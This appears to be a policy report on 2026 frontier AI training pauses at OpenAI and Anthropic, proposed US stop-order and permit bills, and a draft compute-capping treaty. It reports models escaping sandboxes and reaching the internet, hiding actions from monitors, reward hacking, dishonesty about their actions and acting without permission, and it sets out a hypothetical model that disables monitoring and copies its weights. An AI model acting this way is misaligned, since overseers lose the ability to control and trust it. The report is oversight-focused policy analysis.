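On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

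This time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, the same day it dismissed the three safety researchers.

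OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a difficult route. The findings also suggest the August requirements had been too weak, although exposing the gaps took a determined search by advanced models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

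OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, in a decision separate from the September pause. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was worse than Astra in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. On 18 November the company was still holding GPT-6.1 Astra back.

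### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks), but it continued other training.

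The tests resumed after Anthropic introduced software that blocks escape attempts and gave outside testers new security practices to follow. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed too. Some high-risk environments were still closed because staff had to review them by hand first, and others because they needed better monitoring software. Anthropic does not appear to have announced when the last of them reopened.

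Anthropic had also interrupted training in February, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, corrected the environments and continued from an earlier saved copy.

In April Anthropic banned changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could check them, and found problems in more than 10 percent. It later trained an experimental model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the models Anthropic had released did not behave as badly. The experiment supports the case for pausing to repair a training environment, since a model can learn dangerous habits from a flawed one. Anthropic does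 not claim that cheating was the only cause of the July incidents.

### A safety case before each run

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured written evidence of safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this evidence would be a full safety case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but OpenAI would require one earlier, while the model is still changing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers justify training and fine-tuning as well as release.

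A safety case under OpenAI's guidelines would cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the approval procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. An employee from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and assesses the risk independently, and the training team responds.
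3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The board's safety committee would have access to the safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They therefore do not cover the release of a finished model or employees' use of it.

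The procedure works much like a permit that the company issues to itself. The training team has to justify its plans before it can proceed, and the leaders can refuse. A single veto is enough, which is stricter than a majority vote. But the people who decide work for OpenAI, which wants the model and can change the rules. Universities also checked their own recombinant DNA projects in 1976, but NIH could still refuse to fund them.

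California could fine OpenAI for breaking the guidelines if the company included them in its published safety framework. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and has said it is working on a framework to codify the new practices.

Deciding what evidence would be sufficient is harder. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power may be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

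Some employees doubt that better procedures are enough. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have questioned whether to train even more capable models before safety methods improve. Under OpenAI's guidelines, such doubts would stop a run only if at least one senior reviewer shared them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that the problem was culture as well as rules.

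### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. In February 2026, according to Transformer, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and promised to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI employees in July, called for greater coordination instead. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it. On 31 August, Anthropic said that the industry should adopt a lawful, verifiable and effective way to control its pace as soon as possible, and that governments would need to take part.

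Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the plan's three parts. First, frontier developers would host embedded evaluators, independent experts with office space, access badges and company laptops who can watch safety practices from the inside. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, these countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

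Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Compulsory testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be the hardest. He argued that slowing such systems from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make them much safer.

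Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for the others. Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also supported a slowdown. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027. He also suggested a simpler form of cooperation, in which Anthropic could respond to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by holding back its own largest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up.

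President Trump rejected the idea, saying that he was a sufficient safeguard himself and that a slowdown would serve China, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the fears "made up". Chinese officials called them fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times described the demands as an attempt to contain China. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

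Commercial interests could explain some of this disagreement. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, while the leading developers could benefit from limits that kept competitors from catching up. But OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays to their own work, which makes it harder to dismiss their concerns as a sales tactic.

### What outsiders could check

The pauses of 2026 show that a developer can interrupt frontier training and resume it later. At the rental prices Infobae assumed, leaving 100,000 chips idle for the 11 days of the September pause would cost $66 million to $92 million, and OpenAI could have reduced the loss by using the chips for other work. A six-month pause while rivals kept training would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to stop.

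The public learned about several of these pauses only after most or all of the work had resumed:

| What the company stopped | Duration | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | 18 August, after it had resumed |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August, during the hold |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Not stated | 31 August, after they had resumed |
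| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | 31 August, after most had reopened |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | By 25 September |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | 28 September |

OpenAI restarted training its most capable models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Neither company has published records, such as logs of chip use, that would let outsiders confirm the dates.

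Both companies also judged for themselves whether they had met the conditions for restarting. OpenAI has not said who made each decision. In November it wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group might review its judgments about safeguards, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. In the pilot at OpenAI earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Evaluators with continuous access could check such repairs and see whether a paused run had really stopped. They could not order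 the company to keep it stopped, and the company decides whether they have access at all.

The government also depended on the companies' cooperation. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

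## Stop orders and permits in the federal bills of 2026

When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, the government had no power designed to order such a delay. Four proposals circulating in Congress would create one. They differ mainly in what happens while officials are undecided. Under the FRONTIER Act and a rival draft by Anthropic, a run continues unless the government gets it stopped. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act allows training but bars release by developers who refuse federal testing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid advanced training runs until a new federal department permits them.

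### Developer tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Two more members of each party joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers by training compute and by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

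| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use |
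| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act counts spending, but it also requires some revenue. A company with no product would therefore stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which no state law does. Developers would also have to report more kinds of incident than they do in California, New York or Illinois. The theft of a model's parameters and the loss of control of a model would both count, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would therefore probably have to report an agent's escape from its sandbox, although the bill does not define loss of control.

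### Auditors and verification organisations

The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and other safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill includes no method for weighing benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Each verification organisation would have to propose its own methods when applying to the Commerce Department for a licence.

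The organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften them first. It would have seven days to report new information that undermined an earlier approval, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk.

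The developer chooses the organisation and could be tempted to look for a lenient one. The bill guards against this mainly by requiring the department to revoke the licence of an organisation whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

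If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the department took the full 180 days to write its rules, the deadline for hiring an organisation would fall in late August 2028 at the earliest. The bill sets no such delay for emergency orders.

### How an emergency order would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm is much the same as in California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The bill defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending". This could mean that a disaster must be close, or merely that the risk already exists. The wording slightly favours the second reading, because "present" describes the risk, not the harm.

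An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding.
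4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027 and both sides use all the time allowed, the hearing decision comes on 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, so the Secretary has five days to issue a final one.

Before the final order, the developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. So a mistaken order could last 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. At Infobae's rental prices, leaving 100,000 chips idle for that long would cost $270 million to $378 million.

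Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, more than the $6 million to $8.4 million a day that the developer would save by keeping those chips in use. Wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also cover modified copies of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The bill does not require developers to announce a training run, so the Secretary would have to learn of a danger from incident reports, internal-use summaries, verification organisations or whistleblowers. As under the state laws, a developer might also argue that its model is not covered until the run has passed 10^26 operations.

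### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge. The company shared it privately with a few congressional offices before Politico published it in October 2026. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, traces the draft to a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

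Only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and it would have to apply to the federal district court in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to Wiblin, the Secretary would personally have to approve a detailed case explaining how and when the model could cause a catastrophe.

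| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Secretary's request |
| Milder measures | Secretary need not rule them out | Government must prove they would not work |
| Judge's view of the Secretary's findings | Accepts them unless arbitrary or unlawful | Decides the case afresh |
| How long a stop lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | 45 days, then the government must prove its case again |
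| Outside assessors | Need a federal licence | Register with the department |

The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Charlie Bullock, whose paper on federal AI law praised that Act, noted that Anthropic's draft would require developers to employ auditors continuously and would give auditors better access to information. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker overall than the Act, in comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

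Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the draft would leave people less protected than they are now. He said it would require a judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but listed nothing to weigh against that harm. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, objected that Anthropic had hardly changed its June proposals after a summer of escaped agents. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, also found the protection insufficient, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that the draft would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

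*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes an 18 October reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino compared the proposed procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He said courts should guard against misuse of such a substantial power, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use it. The harm thresholds came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He pointed out that a judge could halt a model's internal use as well as its release.

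Zvi rejected the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to stop a model first and go to court quickly afterwards. The FRONTIER Act provides the immediate stop but delays the court case, while Anthropic's draft requires the court case first. A rule that let the Secretary act at once and gave a judge a few days to confirm or cancel the order would address part of both complaints.

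Anthropic promised to revise its language on state powers, reconsider the burden of proof and propose ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. It does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

### Political abuse of a stop order

Anthropic had reason to fear an official who could halt its models without anyone else's approval. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told agencies to stop using its technology. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic called this retaliation for publicly criticising the Pentagon's position in a contract dispute. On 26 March 2026, federal judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. Axios reported that it would relieve the harm to Anthropic's reputation while the case continued.

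In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic halted access to both models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

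The June order shows that the government can interrupt a model quickly by using a law written for another purpose. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and use export controls as before. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would leave those controls in place too.

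A hostile official could also misuse the power by failing to act against a favoured company. Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general, as well as the Secretary, petition the court. The judge would still be a check on unfounded requests, but no single politician could prevent everyone from making one.

### Preemption of state laws

Both bills would preempt, or displace, some state laws. Trump has wanted this since at least November 2025, when he called for a single federal standard in place of 50 state regimes. The idea had already proved unpopular in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a Republican package, according to TechInformed. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money to influence state policy. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle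 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that this effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the main targets. In exchange, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

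Under the bill, states would keep their general laws and their rules protecting children. The bill does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects it would preempt, so California's protections would probably survive. It would block states from requiring approval of training runs as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not mention state orders to stop a run.

Anthropic's draft is less clear on whether states could still halt a model. It includes a clause about state laws and court orders that halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Wiblin found that the leaked text never connects this clause to the part that overrides state law. As written, states would keep the power to halt models, although the clause has little purpose unless Anthropic meant to take that power away. The question matters in practice because, according to Zvi, eight states suing OpenAI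 have asked for a ban on further testing of its advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

Companies have a fair argument for a single set of deadlines and forms. A federal rule would also cover developers in states with no AI law. But Congress may take years to correct a weak rule, and preemption would keep states from adding a stronger one in the meantime. The benefits and drawbacks of preemption are more evenly balanced in the FRONTIER Act than in Anthropic's draft, because states would lose rules about reporting and auditing while the country would gain an emergency stop power that none of the three state laws contains.

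### Federal testing before release

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different arrangement in S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Legisletter's summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations.

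Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, parameters and details of the model's design. Nobody could deploy a system in commerce without meeting these duties. In the text on Congress.wiki, the fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation. A violation lasting a year would bring a fine of at least $365 million, or 7.3 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion.

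The bill does not appear to set a passing score for the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed alarmingly, unless another law prevented it. The programme would mainly produce evidence. LegisTrack notes that the department would report its findings to Congress, which could use them to design permanent rules, and that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An outline of legislation from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, contains a programme with the same name.

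Direct access to the parameters, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft guarantees, would let federal testers repeat an experiment instead of relying on the developer's account of it. But the bill does little about danger before release. Training could continue throughout, and the ban on deployment would not clearly cover a model that the company used only internally.

### From the 2023 pause letter to a federal ban

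The demand that developers stop until they have shown that their work is safe became prominent in March 2023 with the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which the Future of Life Institute published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that was public and verifiable. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would develop shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check.

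More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, then launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. No leading developer paused. The letter did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so nobody could have calculated which planned runs it covered. The letter also called for new regulators dedicated to AI and for tracking of large amounts of computing power.

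Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed both a pause and a regulator in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 and H.R.10538), which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. It sets no minimum length for the pause, unlike the 2023 letter, which set one but gave no test for ending the pause.

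*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. It quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they could not make their models safe. Anthropic has since weakened its promise. Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

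Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, a developer would have to submit a plan before starting work on an advanced model and get approval again before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that developing a qualifying model would require authorisation. The department could inspect models and order a developer to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or disable it.

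People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their intellectual property and face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

### What the ban would cover

Superintelligence would be permanently illegal, so its definition matters, but the sponsors have described it in different ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains.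 A model that equals an average office worker at writing, coding and arithmetic might meet the first description but not the second.

Systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the government or the disempowerment of humanity would also count as superintelligent. The bill would separately ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Chatbots can already write a convincing lie when asked, so the ban could apply to models that millions of people use unless the department set a demanding standard for each ability.

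The published summaries do not specify how much training compute would trigger the temporary pause. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a new model of GPT-4's size, while the 10^26 FLOP used in the other bills would still allow considerable development.

The sponsors could answer that legislators often name a danger and let an expert agency write the technical limits. The NIH did something similar for recombinant DNA, but it could start with a short list of specific experiments. A developer who could face 20 years in prison needs to know before a training run whether the finished model will be illegal, but some abilities become visible only during training.

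### One ambiguous run under the three rules

Suppose each of these bills is fully in force, and a very large developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 58 days on the example cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. On day 40, testers give a saved copy of the model 200 simulated tasks. In three of them, the model switches off its monitoring and tries to copy its parameters to another machine. The developer's staff think the model recognised the simulation and was role-playing. An outside assessor estimates perhaps a 5 percent chance that it would do the same outside a simulation and cause a catastrophe.

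Under the FRONTIER Act the developer probably has nothing to report, because the model never left its sandbox and the test was meant to provoke such behaviour. If the assessor only withdraws its earlier approval, it has seven days to report this, the developer has seven to respond, and the assessor has another seven to judge the response. That takes until day 61, after the run has ended. If the assessor calls the risk imminent, the Secretary hears of it by day 43 and can stop the run at once. If the Secretary is unconvinced or does not act, the run finishes.

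Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would get the same warning by day 43 but would then have to persuade a judge. The department could hardly use three ambiguous results out of 200 to explain how and when a catastrophe would occur, so its request would probably fail. A later request could still succeed if better evidence appeared, and the judge could block the finished model's use and release.

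The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would not affect the run, which ends on day 58 as planned. But the Energy Department could demand the parameters and repeat the tests under conditions the model was less likely to recognise. This might settle the disagreement, which a legal hearing could not do without new experiments. Meanwhile the developer's staff could probably use the model.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the run would not start during the pause. Once the department had rules, it would review the plan before day 1, without knowing the results of day 40. Those results could count as a precursor characteristic, and the department could order the developer to disable the model. If the developer's staff were right, the company would lose a harmless model after spending $240 million to $336 million on chip time.

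### The cost of each kind of mistake

An authority can stop a safe run or allow a dangerous one. If p is the chance that the run is dangerous, stopping it makes sense when

p × cost of the catastrophe > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

At the assessor's estimate of 5 percent, a 45-day stop that costs $300 million in idle chips breaks even if the catastrophe would cost $5.7 billion. The stop would not be worth its cost for damage of $1 billion, the minimum in the bills, but would easily be worth it for damage of $100 billion. The calculation assumes that the stop would prevent the harm, and it leaves out lost sales and delayed benefits. Even so, it shows why people who agree on the odds can disagree about the rule, since they may imagine catastrophes of very different sizes.

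Permits also delay runs that show no warning signs. If one run in 100 were dangerous and each review caused the same $300 million delay, permits would cost about $30 billion for every catastrophe they prevented. Stop orders would be far cheaper, but they work only if somebody notices the danger in time. The case for permits is strongest if the worst outcomes are enormous or irreversible and a model could hide the warning signs. Quick reviews would strengthen the case, because most of the cost comes from waiting.

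The two bills would also have opposite effects if officials did nothing. Every training run would continue if the Secretary of Commerce ignored the FRONTIER Act, while the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could last indefinitely if a president never appointed anyone to lead the new department. Even a willing government would need time. NIH already had staff, and it still took sixteen months to turn the Asilomar recommendations into rules.

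Competition with China is the most common objection to an American pause. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead. If Chinese developers kept training, a long American halt could give the lead to companies that American inspectors cannot reach. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and use export controls to slow others down, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not either was in place. The objection is much weaker against an order that stops one suspicious model for 45 days. A country as far ahead as Trump claims could stop one model for that long without losing its lead, and an accident with the leading model would also damage its position.

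Some safety advocates find the proposed ban excessive too. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the ban's sponsors with taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that his group preferred a more measured approach.

### Prospects after the November elections

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. In September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Senate Republican leader John Thune was close to proposing a bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying a report by Punchbowl, says disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and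 objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

Like the whistleblower bill, these bills lapse in January. Before the elections, Zvi warned that Republicans might use the remaining weeks to pass broad preemption with weak enforcement. Democrats, who have largely resisted preemption, can now wait for their own majorities.

With 56 seats, Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills, and 11 to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties, and Trump might accept a modest stop-order power in return for preemption of state laws, since he wants a single federal standard. The elections have made that exchange less attractive to Democrats, who may demand stronger enforcement or narrower preemption. A permit requirement is much less likely to become law while Trump is president,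 because his June 2026 order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models.

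## A treaty that caps training and protects informants

None of the American bills could stop a training run in China. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would ban large runs everywhere. The treaty would rely partly on informants, people inside a secret project who report it to a foreign government or an international body. The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but so far only to exchange views and set up a way to warn each other of serious incidents.

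### Two compute thresholds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people at every mental task. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The treaty would therefore start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and recruit other states. A technical body under the council would run the system, and either country could veto its decisions.

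| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and possible monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would start at about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4 and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally favour lower thresholds than those in existing laws. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty would set a separate limit for older models because anyone can already download many of them. Governments can't recall those models but might still prevent major changes to them.

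The treaty would require a permit for training runs between its two main thresholds. Before a run, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

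American companies would therefore have to show their training code to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies would have to show theirs to American officials. The draft limits the risk of theft by allowing supervised review on site and forbidding inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but an expert could still remember a valuable idea. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

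The draft also bans or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

### Registering and inspecting chips

The draft would require each country to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. Countries would have to move these clusters into monitored facilities and submit the register within 120 days, then update it at least every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

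Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the ban's threshold, assuming a faster number format and higher utilisation than in the earlier examples.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration | Can authorities find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
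| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Unclear |
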